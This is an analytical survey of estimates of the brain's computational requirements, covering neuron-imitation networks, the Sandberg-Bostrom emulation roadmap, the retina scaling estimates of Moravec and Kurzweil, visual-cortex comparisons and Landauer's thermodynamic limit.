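When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough to reproduce its behaviour. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from one known mechanism, which suggests that the size of the network needed depends at least partly on the cell itself and not only on how the network was trained.

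However, 10^21 FLOP/s is a weak estimate for the whole brain, because a network's size gives only an upper bound on the computation needed to imitate a neuron. In 2023 Aaron Spieler, Anna Levina and colleagues matched the same data with a model that had fewer than ten thousand adjustable parameters, where the original network had millions. Their model keeps a set of memory variables that fade at different speeds, and a small network combines them. If the model uses each parameter once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition, it needs at most 2 × 10^7 FLOP/s. The whole brain would then need about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, 500 times less than the earlier estimate. The estimate fell because the new model's form is better suited to a cell in which the effects of past inputs fade over time.

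The first imitation network did not clearly need fewer operations than the cell simulation it imitated. By Izhikevich's figure for one compartment, simulating the cell's 639 compartments takes about 8 × 10^8 FLOP/s. The real simulation probably takes several times that, because it has more types of channel and shorter time steps. If an imitation network needs many operations, that may only mean that layers of artificial neurons are an inefficient way to reproduce the physics of a dendrite.

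All these networks learned to copy a simulation with random inputs. A living neuron receives structured inputs and may use only a small part of what it could do with arbitrary ones, and the neurons downstream may ignore timing differences of a millisecond. Both possibilities would lower the estimate. But the simulated cell was a rat's, and a human cell may need more computation. Segev and London's group later found that simulated human pyramidal cells were harder to imitate than rat ones.

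| Model of each neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4 × 10^3 to 4 × 10^4 | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 1.2 × 10^6 | 10^17 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, five compartments | 6 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^17 |
| Imitation by Spieler and colleagues | up to 2 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^18 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 1,000 compartments | 1.2 × 10^9 | 10^20 |
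| Imitation by Beniaguev and colleagues | 10^10 | 10^21 |

### The levels of the 2008 roadmap

In 2008, after a workshop in Oxford, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, which estimates the computation needed to simulate a brain at successive levels of detail. Each level keeps what the previous one represents and adds something smaller.

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s |
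|---|---|---|
| Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Spiking network | Firing of each neuron, changing state of synapses | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages within the cell | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 |
| Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, activity of genes | 10^26 |
| Protein complexes | The states that groups of joined proteins are in | 10^27 |
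| Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell those groups are | 10^30 |
| Single molecules | Random behaviour of each molecule | 10^43 |

The spiking-network figure is 10^15 synapses multiplied by a thousand updates a second and one operation per update, so it belongs with the clock-driven estimates. The electrophysiology figure is a hundred times higher than a thousand Hodgkin-Huxley compartments per neuron would give, so it assumes even finer detail than that.

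Sandberg and Bostrom did not claim to know which level of detail is needed. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants put it somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolome. The computation required at those two levels differs by seven orders of magnitude, so the poll did little to narrow the estimate. Two participants thought that the states or positions of protein complexes might have to be modelled at first, but that simpler models could be enough once researchers understood the basics.

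Nobody expects to run the simulation described in the bottom row. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that simulations of individual atoms usually cover picoseconds or nanoseconds and reach a few microseconds on the best hardware, whereas an ion channel can take milliseconds to open. They see such simulations as a way to supply numbers for models that need less computation. A researcher simulates one channel atom by atom, finds how fast it opens at a given voltage, and puts that rate into equations like Hodgkin and Huxley's. The larger model can then use the result without repeating the molecular calculation.

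### Totals for a mouse and a human

Zanichelli and colleagues made their own estimate with a method that Michael Skocik and Lyle Long used in 2014. They wrote out the equations for a neuron and a synapse, counted the arithmetic operations in one time step, and multiplied by the number of time steps and the number of neurons or synapses. They estimated the computation for two versions. The simple version has integrate-and-fire neurons, and synapses whose effect rises and fades along a fixed curve. The more complex version has Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments, and synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen when spikes come in quick succession. Both versions leave out long-term changes in the synapses, so neither can form lasting memories. They also leave out non-neuronal cells and neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond.

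*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, an online summary by Zanichelli and colleagues, gives the totals as 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s (5 × 10^15 to 10^16) for a mouse and about 10 exaFLOP/s (10^19) for a human. A mouse brain has a volume of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres and about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre, which gives about 2.2 × 10^11 synapses. With time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, each synapse is updated 10,000 times a second, for a total of 2.2 × 10^15 updates a second. The mouse total therefore works out at two to five operations per update. With the same time step, the human total works out at three to six, if the brain has the 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses that AI Impacts estimated.

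Nearly all of this computation goes into the synapses. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, gives the same totals for simulations with the simplest possible neurons. Integrate-and-fire neurons would use less than a thousandth of the human total, and replacing them with five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons would add only about 5% to it. So if a simulation updates every synapse at every step, the choice of neuron model has little effect on the total until each neuron has hundreds of compartments.

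That changes if the program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues found that this lowers the total by several orders of magnitude, even in the complex version. The Hodgkin-Huxley neurons still need constant updating because their voltages and gates change continuously. Using Izhikevich's operation count, these neurons alone take 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, more than the top of Carlsmith's range for synaptic events. So for an efficient program, the main point of dispute is which neuron model to use.

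Schons also gives a per-neuron estimate between these cases. An "uncomplicated" model with 100 to 10,000 parameters takes 1 million to 10 million operations a second, or 10^17 to 10^18 operations a second for the human brain.

A detailed simulation can also stand next to an estimate without having much to do with it. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, simulated small spheres of neurons with equations of the Hodgkin-Huxley type, in steps of a hundredth of a millisecond. For the computing power of the brain, however, they used a formula with three factors:

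FLOP/s = number of neurons × FLOP per spike × spikes per second

They count one operation for each synapse that contributes input to a spike, or 1,000 to 10,000 operations per spike, and they use maximum firing rates of 1,000 to 2,000 spikes a second. The low end is 86 billion neurons × 1,000 operations per spike × 1,000 spikes a second, or 86 petaFLOP/s. The high end is 86 billion × 10,000 × 2,000, or 1.72 exaFLOP/s. Neither figure depends on the ion channels they simulated. Both come from the synapse formula, with firing rates about a thousand times higher than the brain's energy supply allows. At one spike a second, the same method gives 9 × 10^13 to 9 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

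Ma and Guo get a still higher figure, 6.24 × 10^18, from how much information they think the brain stores and reads out in repeating patterns of activity. They assume that the brain can tell apart moments separated by the Planck time, 5 × 10^-44 seconds, which physicists regard as the shortest meaningful interval. A neuron's spike lasts a millisecond or two, about forty orders of magnitude longer. Because information grows only with the logarithm of the number of moments, a realistic interval would lower the result by a factor of ten or more. But the assumption has no basis in biology, so the result should carry no weight.

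### Dendrites as convolutional networks

Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, argued in a 2015 blog post that Kurzweil's figure was far too low because it ignored dendrites. Dettmers estimated 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which he regarded as a lower bound. He concluded from this estimate that a technological singularity was unlikely in this century.

Dettmers compared a neuron to a convolutional network, which slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over its input and multiplies the two at every position. He assigned filters to the cells of the cerebellum according to the shape of their dendrites. He gave each Purkinje cell a filter of 10 × 1,000 × 5 (branches × dendrites × time steps) and an input of 100,000 synapses over the same five time steps. He put the number of Purkinje cells at about 100 million, and they account for most of his total.

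The filter has 50,000 weights and the input has 500,000 numbers, so sliding the filter over the input takes 2.5 × 10^10 multiplications per cell, or 2.5 × 10^18 for all the Purkinje cells. If each cell repeats this 200 times a second, the rate Dettmers quotes from Kurzweil, and each multiplication comes with an addition, the total is 10^21 operations per second. Dettmers may have arranged the calculation differently, but this version uses his dimensions and gives nearly his result.

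The problem with Dettmers's estimate is that it treats a dendrite as a convolution, which slides a filter over the inputs and so uses each input in tens of thousands of multiplications. A signal in a real dendrite enters at one place and spreads to the neighbouring pieces of membrane, which a compartment model can calculate with a few operations per piece at each time step. Simulating a Purkinje cell with a thousand Hodgkin-Huxley compartments would take 1.2 × 10^9 FLOP/s, and simulating 100 million of them would take 1.2 × 10^17. That is about nine thousand times less than Dettmers's figure, even though the model still includes dendritic spikes.

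Dettmers knew about the method that needs less computation. He wrote that brain simulations solve the equations for the spread of charge efficiently, and accurately enough to reproduce the activity of real neurons. He preferred convolution because engineers know how to train it, whereas he thought the usual simulations could not learn their parameters. That worry was reasonable in 2015, but programmers have since written simulators that can adjust the parameters of Hodgkin-Huxley models by gradient descent, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe several uses of them. Even if convolution were easier to train, the computation it requires would not measure how much is needed to reproduce what the dendrite does.

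### Proteins, genes and slow signals

Dettmers also lists things his figure leaves out, among them glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), chains of reactions between proteins, and changes in gene activity. The philosopher Paul Thagard made a similar argument about proteins in 2002. A neuron contains about a billion proteins, many of which respond to signals by changing shape or altering other molecules. If each protein, rather than each neuron, counts as a processor, the brain has 10^20 processors instead of 10^11. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap lists the resulting estimate as 10^23 operations per second, which implies a thousand operations per protein per second.

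Some enzymes work that fast, but a typical one processes about ten molecules a second. At that rate, the proteins in Thagard's estimate would perform 10^21 operations a second, a hundredth of the listed figure. Even this lower figure counts every protein as a processor, although many of them do work that a liver cell also needs, such as producing energy or clearing away waste.

More generally, slow processes need few updates. Dettmers himself says that genes help a neuron adapt over minutes to hours. A simulation that updated 20,000 genes in every neuron once a minute, at a thousand FLOP per update, would need 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, less than for one-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. Neuromodulators and glia mostly act over seconds or longer, and a neuromodulator often reaches many cells at once, so the same reasoning applies to them. They may be essential to how a brain behaves and still add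 little to the total. This is a reason to doubt the claim in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* that neuromodulators and glia raise the total by orders of magnitude, though the claim is reasonable for dendrites, which act within milliseconds.

The answer does not work for chemistry that is both fast and local. Calcium can rise and fall within a single dendritic spine in a fraction of a second. As with the chemistry of learning, simulating this at every synapse in millisecond steps would take a great deal of computation, 10^19 FLOP/s or more at a hundred FLOP per step. This detail would be unnecessary if a simple rule could predict the outcome, but nobody has tested that for most synapses.

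Noise is another reason to expect that much of the detail can be left out. The same stimulus does not produce exactly the same spikes twice. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that an emulation may differ from the original brain by as much as the brain differs from itself when an experiment is repeated. By this standard, effects too small to stand out from that variation do not have to be right. The brain also tolerates changes in the speed of its ion channels. Their gates work about three times as fast for every 10 °C of warming, so a fever of two degrees speeds them up by about a quarter. People with a mild fever can still talk and do sums, so these abilities cannot depend on getting the rates right to within a few per cent.

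But a simulation may tolerate errors in a quantity and still need to include it. It might behave normally with all its calcium levels 20% too high, yet never learn anything if calcium were left out. Noise is a good reason not to track individual molecules, because their random motions average out, but it is a weaker reason not to track concentrations, which are those averages.

### Microtubules

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff propose that the brain's computation happens in its microtubules, protein tubes that give cells their shape and carry material inside them. In a 2014 review, they counted 10^9 units of the protein tubulin in each neuron and assumed that each can switch between states ten million times a second. That gives 10^16 operations per second for one neuron, about the same as Kurzweil's estimate for the whole brain, and 10^27 for all the brain's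 neurons.

The weak part of this estimate is the switching rate, not the tubulin count. The rate relies mainly on one group's reports of electrical resonances in microtubules outside living cells, and there is no accepted mechanism by which such fast switching would affect when a neuron fires. If the switching doesn't affect firing, or something else that reaches other cells, a simulation can leave it out without changing behaviour.

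Penrose and Hameroff propose that the tubulin units enter a shared quantum state, and that its collapse produces moments of consciousness and influences the neuron's spikes. In 2000 Max Tegmark calculated that collisions with surrounding ions and water would destroy such a state in about 10^-13 seconds, too soon to affect a spike, which lasts about ten billion times longer. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed his assumptions in 2002 and calculated 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds, which is still shorter than a spike. They suggested that the cell's structure might protect the state for longer.

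A 2024 experiment provided some support for the theory. Sana Khan, Michael Wiest and colleagues gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, and the rats took about a minute longer than usual to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. The result is consistent with anaesthetics acting partly on microtubules. But it is not evidence of quantum states or of ten million switches a second, and microtubules could affect anaesthesia through their ordinary roles in transport and structural support.

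Even if the theory is correct, 10^27 operations a second may not be enough to simulate a brain. Penrose argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human understanding involves something no algorithm can do. If he is right, no computer would match the brain, however fast it was. Most logicians and computer scientists who have examined the argument reject it, partly because it assumes that human mathematicians reason consistently.

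## Estimates from reproducing one brain region and scaling up

Counting spikes and modelling neurons both require somebody to decide how much a synapse or a dendrite computes, and nobody can measure that. If a program already does the job of some part of the brain, there is a way around the problem, because anyone can count the operations that a program performs. The estimate for the whole brain is then

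operations per second = cost of the program × (size of brain ÷ size of region)

If a region makes up a thousandth of the brain, and a program needs 10^11 operations a second to do what that region does, then simulating the whole brain should take about 10^14 operations a second. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. Because the program only has to reproduce what the region does, the estimate can be much lower than one based on modelling the region's neurons. But the program may do only part of the region's work, and the rest of the brain may be harder to imitate. People also disagree about how to measure the region's share of the brain, and that choice alone can change the result by a factor of a thousand.

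### Moravec's retina

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts from the retina, a paper-thin layer of about 100 million neurons at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand the retina unusually well, and Moravec had spent years writing vision programs for robots. Light-sensitive cells in the retina pass their signals through several kinds of intermediate cell to the ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Each of the nerve's roughly one million fibres signals a difference in brightness across a small patch of the image, which usually means an edge, or a change from one moment to the next, which usually means motion.

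Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second. That gives:

- 1 million detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions per image
- 100 million instructions × 10 images a second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 (brain volume ÷ retina volume) = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second

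The inputs are rough. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec estimated that a detection takes "a few hundred" instructions, which would raise the total about threefold, and called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation". Ten images a second is about the rate at which people stop seeing separate frames, but they can still notice flicker at up to 50 flashes a second. Barak Pearlmutter, an expert Carlsmith consulted, expected the robot-vision figures themselves to be accurate.

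Moravec's 10^14 instructions per second is only 1,000 per neuron for a brain of 100 billion neurons. He accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure was meant for very efficient programs that use a million instructions per second to imitate the combined function of about a thousand neurons. Even the simple integrate-and-fire model needs 4,000 to 40,000 FLOP/s per neuron, so his estimate assumes that programmers can find similar shortcuts for the rest of the brain.

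### How 10^13 became 10^14

In the early 1970s, Moravec compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10^12 operations per second. Many of his colleagues found this estimate horribly pessimistic, because they thought the machines AI laboratories then had, which could do about a million operations per second, were enough. In the mid-1980s he did the retina calculation and got 10^13. Moravec (2004) writes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he scaled by neuron count that time. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

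Moravec's recollection of the 1980s doesn't quite fit his numbers. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neuron count gives 10^12. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he multiplied by 10,000, a compromise between the neuron ratio of 1,000 and the volume ratio of 100,000. He dropped this compromise in the 1990s.

Anders Sandberg, later co-author of the 2008 roadmap, objected to scaling by volume in a published exchange with Moravec. He argued that the retina and the brain are built too differently, and that neuron count is the better measure. Moravec replied that evolution could just as easily have used the same energy and material to make two small neurons instead of one large one, so a large neuron presumably does as much as two small ones. This argument is reasonable for tissue made mostly of cell bodies and synapses. But much of the human brain's volume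 is long-distance wiring, which carries signals without processing them much, and the retina has hardly any of it.

A simpler problem with the ratio of 100,000 is that Moravec's retina is too small. He gives it an area of less than 100 square millimetres. Carlsmith cites a later weight from Moravec of 0.02 grams, and one from Sarpeshkar of 0.4 grams, which assumes an area of 2,500 square millimetres. Sarpeshkar's area is too large, because a human eyeball is about 24 millimetres across and has a total surface of about 1,800 square millimetres, of which the retina lines perhaps 1,100. In 2000 Moravec described the retina's edge- and motion-detecting circuitry as a tenth of a millimetre thick. With an area of 1,100 square millimetres, that circuitry has a volume of 0.11 cubic centimetres, and the brain is about 14,000 times as large, not 100,000. Moravec's method then gives 1.4 × 10^13 instructions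 per second, close to his 1988 figure.

### The check against Deep Blue

Moravec thought that computer chess supported his estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that processed chess moves as fast as a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer would. This is about a thirtieth of 100 million MIPS. The two players were nearly equal, so Kasparov's brain must have been applying about a thirtieth of its power to chess, which Moravec found plausible. (Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, adds that hardly anyone else could manage it.)

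The one-thirtieth figure comes from dividing one estimate by the other, not from measurement, and other values sound just as plausible. If the brain performed 10^16 instructions per second, Kasparov would have been using a three-thousandth of it. By Moravec's own reckoning, people do general-purpose calculation at less than one instruction per second, so a brain's efficiency at an unnatural task can be almost anything. Deep Blue also used far more computation than good chess needs. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program on a mobile phone, played at grandmaster level while examining about 20,000 positions per second, roughly a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

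Moravec also checked his estimate against the brain's memory capacity. If each of 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. General-purpose computers have tended to have about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, which again suggests 100 million MIPS. However, he also lists exceptions in both directions, such as video processors with many MIPS per megabyte and data libraries with many megabytes per MIPS. The ratio seems to depend on what a machine is used for, so it's a poor guide to the brain's computing speed.

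### Kurzweil's three regions

In 2005 Kurzweil compared Moravec's retina estimate, scaled up to the whole brain by weight rather than volume, with two others. One was based on the work of Lloyd Watts, whose group wrote software modelled on parts of the human auditory system. It could separate the voices in a teleconference using cues such as the difference between a sound's arrival times at the two ears. Watts estimated that locating sounds as well as a human does takes 10^11 calculations per second (cps). Kurzweil assumed that the regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons and multiplied by 1,000 to get 10^14 cps for the whole brain.

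The other estimate came from a University of Texas simulation of a piece of cerebellum with 10,000 neurons. The simulation needed about 10^8 cps, or 10^4 per neuron. At that rate, the brain's 10^11 neurons would need 10^15 cps.

Kurzweil argued that the similar results corroborated the approach. But he scaled the retina by weight and the other two regions by neurons. With neuron count for all three, the agreement disappears:

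| Region | Cost of the program, per second | Neurons | Cost per neuron, per second | Whole brain, by neuron count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 10^9 instructions | 10^8 | 10 | 10^12 |
| Sound localisation | 10^11 calculations | 10^8 | 1,000 | 10^14 |
| Piece of cerebellum | 10^8 calculations | 10^4 | 10,000 | 10^15 |

The computation per neuron differs by a factor of a thousand between the retina and the cerebellum. Some of this may reflect a real difference between the regions, but much of it probably comes from comparing different kinds of program. The Texas program simulated individual neurons and their synapses, while Moravec's edge detector was a functional simulation. The Texas program's 10^4 cps per neuron falls within the range for integrate-and-fire neurons, as expected.

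Scaling the cerebellum by neuron count also assumes that its neurons are as well connected as the brain's average neuron. The Texas model had about 300,000 synapses, or 30 per neuron, whereas the brain averages more than a thousand per neuron. Scaling by synapses instead, to the 10^14 that Kurzweil assumed, gives about 3 × 10^16 cps.

The auditory estimate depends on which neurons are assumed to locate sounds. Kurzweil assigned the task to regions of the auditory cortex, but the brain first compares the timing of sounds at the two ears in a much smaller cluster of neurons in the brainstem. Scaling up from that cluster alone would raise the estimate by orders of magnitude. Accounting for everything else the auditory cortex does would also raise it, because a program that only locates sounds needs less computation than a full replacement would.

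### Why he chose 10^16, and 10^19 for a copy

The three regions gave Kurzweil a range of 10^14 to 10^15 cps. Because reverse engineering of the brain was at such an early stage, he added a factor of ten and used 10^16 in his forecasts. He called this conservative because a higher requirement makes human-level hardware arrive later. Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005) quotes him giving the same figure, "about 10 quadrillion calculations a second", for a functional equivalent of every brain region, and he used it again in the 2011 debate with Allen. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) says that his functional estimates ranged from 10^14 to 10^16, so within a year he was including the safety margin in the range itself.

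Precision mattered little to him because he expected computing power to grow so fast that an estimate a thousand times too low would delay his forecast by only about eight years, and one a million times too low by about fifteen. Errors that large would make the estimate nearly useless for designing a machine.

He defended functional simulation by analogy with the pancreas. Engineers were testing implants that measured blood glucose and released insulin to keep glucose within limits, without simulating individual pancreatic cells. The analogy is little help in judging how much computation a functional simulation of the brain would save, because controlling blood sugar has one main input and a known purpose.

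Kurzweil thought that uploading a particular person might require simulating neurons, their branches and their synapses. He rounded his earlier figure of 2 × 10^16 synaptic transactions per second to 10^16 and allowed a thousand calculations for each transaction, to cover the complicated ways signals combine in dendrites. This gives 10^19 calculations per second, which he regarded as an upper bound. If neurons spiked once a second instead of 200 times, the same calculation would give 10^17.

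### The later books

Kurzweil's later books moved the functional figure down. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he proposed that the neocortex consists of about 300 million pattern recognisers, small groups of neurons that each learn to respond to one pattern. He allowed 3,000 calculations for one cycle of a recogniser and 100 cycles a second:

3 × 10^8 recognisers × 3,000 calculations × 100 cycles a second ≈ 10^14 cps

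He noted that this matched Moravec's estimate and the bottom of his own 2005 range, but he still described 10^16 as the conservative choice. The match is weak evidence, because the 3,000 calculations came from his theory of the neocortex rather than from measurement. Nobody had built a program that did a recogniser's job at human level.

Kurzweil lowered his estimate in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He now explained 10^16 as an upper bound, based on 10^11 neurons with 10^3 synapses each, firing about 10^2 times a second. He accepted that real neurons fire closer to once a second, which made 10^14 the brain's likely maximum, and he thought the true figure could be as low as 10^13. This moved him from the upper part to the lower end of the range that Carlsmith had reached by counting spikes. The revision came from better data on firing rates, not from new programs that reproduce brain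 regions, which is odd because he had first used such programs to justify the number.

### Newer models of the retina

Moravec's program covers only part of what the retina does. The retina also adapts to light levels that vary a billionfold over a day, anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and suppresses vision while the eyes jump between points. Carlsmith therefore looked at neural networks trained to predict the spikes of ganglion cells.

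Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer network in 2019 on recordings from salamander retinas. Its predictions for natural images had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the recorded responses, compared with 0.8 for the retina's own reliability. The network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one cell's output for one second. Most of that computation is in the first layer, which many cells can share. Stephen Baccus, one of the researchers, could imagine 2,500 cells sharing it. Each cell would then need about 10^7 FLOP/s, and a million ganglion cells would need 10^13 FLOP/s. If only ten cells shared the layer, about as many as in a typical experiment, the total would be 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

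In 2017 Batty and colleagues modeled primate retinal cells with a different kind of network, which captured about 80% of the variation that any model could explain. The network uses about 10^5 FLOP for each 0.83-millisecond step. Carlsmith wasn't sure how many cells could share a network, so he assumed one per cell, which gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina.

These figures are 10,000 and 100,000 times higher than Moravec's 10^9. The extra functions of the retina probably account for only a small part of the gap. A more important reason is that the networks have the harder task of predicting individual spikes, while Moravec required only the edges and movements that the spikes convey. The rest of the brain may not need exact spike times. The networks are also early attempts, and nobody has tried very hard to make them efficient. Carlsmith points out that an ordinary image classifier can name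 the objects in a picture 20 times as large, ten times a second, using 10^10 FLOP/s. Such a classifier must already detect edges, along with much else.

None of this shows that Moravec was right, because a full replacement for the retina could need more computation than these networks use. The networks processed small black-and-white images under a narrow range of conditions, did not adapt to changing light, and still made errors.

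### Mass, neurons, synapses or energy

The scaling measure then multiplies whatever uncertainty there is about the retina. Carlsmith worked out the ratio of brain to retina in several ways and applied each to all three programs:

| What is compared | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From 10^13 (2019 network) | From 10^14 (2017 network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
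| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

The estimates range from 10^12 to 10^20 operations per second, a wider range than spike counting gives. The choice of program accounts for five of these eight orders of magnitude, and the measure used to scale up to the whole brain accounts for the other three.

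Energy looks like the most principled measure, since a brain with limited energy should use it roughly where it does useful work. But the retina's energy use in this table comes from Sarpeshkar's weight of 0.4 grams, so it isn't independent of the row for mass. The ratio is also too low because the area used is too large. Synapse count is a better measure than neuron count if most computation happens at synapses, but Carlsmith couldn't trace the figure of a billion synapses for the retina.

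Neuron count is the worst of the four scaling measures for the whole brain, because the result depends mainly on the cerebellum's granule cells, which each have very few inputs. The cerebellum makes up only about a tenth of the brain's mass and uses less than a tenth of its energy.

Even if we could measure size perfectly, the retina might not be typical of the brain. It is probably less able to learn than the rest of the brain. Its signals flow mostly in one direction, while in the cortex they loop back constantly, and its cells have fewer connections. It also has to be thin and transparent, because light passes through most of it before reaching the photoreceptors. These differences suggest that the average piece of brain could be harder to imitate. Moravec thought the opposite, because vision matters so much for survival that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than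 into most tissue. Several retina specialists were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from it, and Markus Meister told Carlsmith that it isn't particularly simple compared with other circuits. Of the differences, learning seems the hardest to dismiss, since we can't tell from a program with fixed rules for finding edges how much computation it would take to learn new rules.

### Image recognition and the visual cortex

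The cortex does learn, so a program that did the work of a cortical region would be a better starting point. Carlsmith compared networks that classify photographs with the visual cortex. One such network, EfficientNet-B2, takes about 10^9 FLOP per picture. On a standard test with 1,000 categories, its five guesses include the right label 95% of the time, about as often as a practised human's do. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s.

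Some evidence suggests that such networks and the visual cortex do similar things. The early layers of the networks contain units that respond to lines at particular angles, as do neurons in V1, the first cortical area to process vision. A 2019 study used a network trained on photographs to predict spikes in monkey V1, and the predictions accounted for about half of the variation that the images could explain. But it can be easy to explain that much variation without understanding what a system does. Kording told Carlsmith that you can explain half the variation in your computer's transistors by noticing that the computer is off at night.

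V1 has somewhere between 0.3% and 3% of the brain's neurons. Dividing 10^10 FLOP/s by that share gives 3 × 10^11 to 3 × 10^12 for the whole brain, far below most other estimates. This can't stand as it is, because it treats V1 as if it did nothing except classify pictures, and as if the network did that as well as people do. Carlsmith's version of the method has a correction for each:

brain FLOP/s = network FLOP/s × extra needed for human level ÷ (share of the region's capacity used for the task × region's share of the brain)

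The task probably uses only a small share of V1's capacity. In mice, the V1 neurons that respond to images also reflect how the animal is moving, and their response to the same image changes with where the mouse thinks it is in a maze. Human V1 fills in missing steps in a moving pattern. In the monkey study, what the animal saw explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half the neurons. Carlsmith uses figures like these to suggest at least 7% as one possible starting point for estimating V1's share, though the variation a model explains isn't the same as the capacity a task uses.

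The extra computation needed to reach human-level performance is just as uncertain. People can probably recognise well over 10,000 kinds of object and about 5,000 faces. In 2019, classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects at odd angles and in unusual places, than on other benchmarks. Within a year, a better network recovered much of the loss. In one comparison where people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, networks did better than people on clean images but mostly did worse on distorted ones.

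Scaling up from V1 gives 5 × 10^12 to 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain if classification uses 7% of V1's capacity and matching human performance takes no extra computation. If classification uses only 1% and matching human performance takes a hundred times as much computation, the estimate rises to between 3 × 10^15 and 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, still within the range of 10^13 to 10^17 from counting spikes. Getting well above that range would take even more pessimistic guesses, so Carlsmith treats the visual cortex estimates as weak evidence that the range isn't much too low. He gives even less weight to the retina networks, which suggest higher figures.

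The amount of brain a task uses doesn't always reflect how much computation the task needs. Multiplying two large numbers in your head occupies many neurons for many seconds, but a computer does it with one operation. Recognising objects is a fairer test, because animals have relied on it to find food and avoid predators for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution has had time to make it efficient. Many of the tasks people most want machines to do, such as planning or proving theorems, are recent uses of the brain, and nobody knows whether the brain's efficiency at them is closer to its efficiency at vision or at mental arithmetic.

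## Checking the figures against energy and communication, and combining them

The estimates so far all depend on a judgement of how much a synapse, a dendrite or a patch of cortex computes. We can check them without that judgement by using the brain's energy use and the communication between its neurons. Energy use gives a rough upper limit, and communication allows a comparison with computers of known speed. Carlsmith considered both in his 2020 survey, along with spike counting and scaling up from brain regions, and arrived at the figure of 10^15 FLOP/s that others have since used.

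### The heat of an erased bit

Erasing a bit means setting it to zero, whatever its value was before. The memory could have been in either of two states and is now in one, so it has become more orderly. By the second law of thermodynamics, its surroundings must become less orderly to make up for that. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that each erased bit therefore releases at least

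k × T × ln 2

joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. For a brain, the temperature that matters is that of the blood and skull, which carry its heat away. That is about 310 K, which makes the minimum 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

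This result depends very little on biology. Some estimates put the brain's power at only 10 watts, and perhaps 40% of its energy goes to upkeep instead of signalling, but accounting for both lowers the ceiling only by a factor of about three.

Converting erased bits into FLOP requires the further assumption that the brain does something like ordinary computer arithmetic. When a computer adds two 8-bit numbers, it starts with 16 bits and ends with 8, so it erases at least 8. Real circuits erase many more. By one estimate, even an efficient digital circuit erases about 512 bits to multiply two 8-bit numbers. The calculation can also use ATP molecules in place of bits, since 20 watts corresponds to about 2 × 10^20 of them a second.

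| Assumed price of one FLOP | Most FLOP/s on 20 watts |
|---|---|
| One erased bit | 7 × 10^21 |
| Eight erased bits | 9 × 10^20 |
| One molecule of ATP | 2 × 10^20 |
| Ten molecules of ATP | 2 × 10^19 |
| 512 erased bits | 10^19 |

Carlsmith gives little weight to the last row because the brain may be more like an analogue circuit than a digital one. An analogue circuit can multiply with 4 to 8 transistors, while a digital circuit needs about 3,000.

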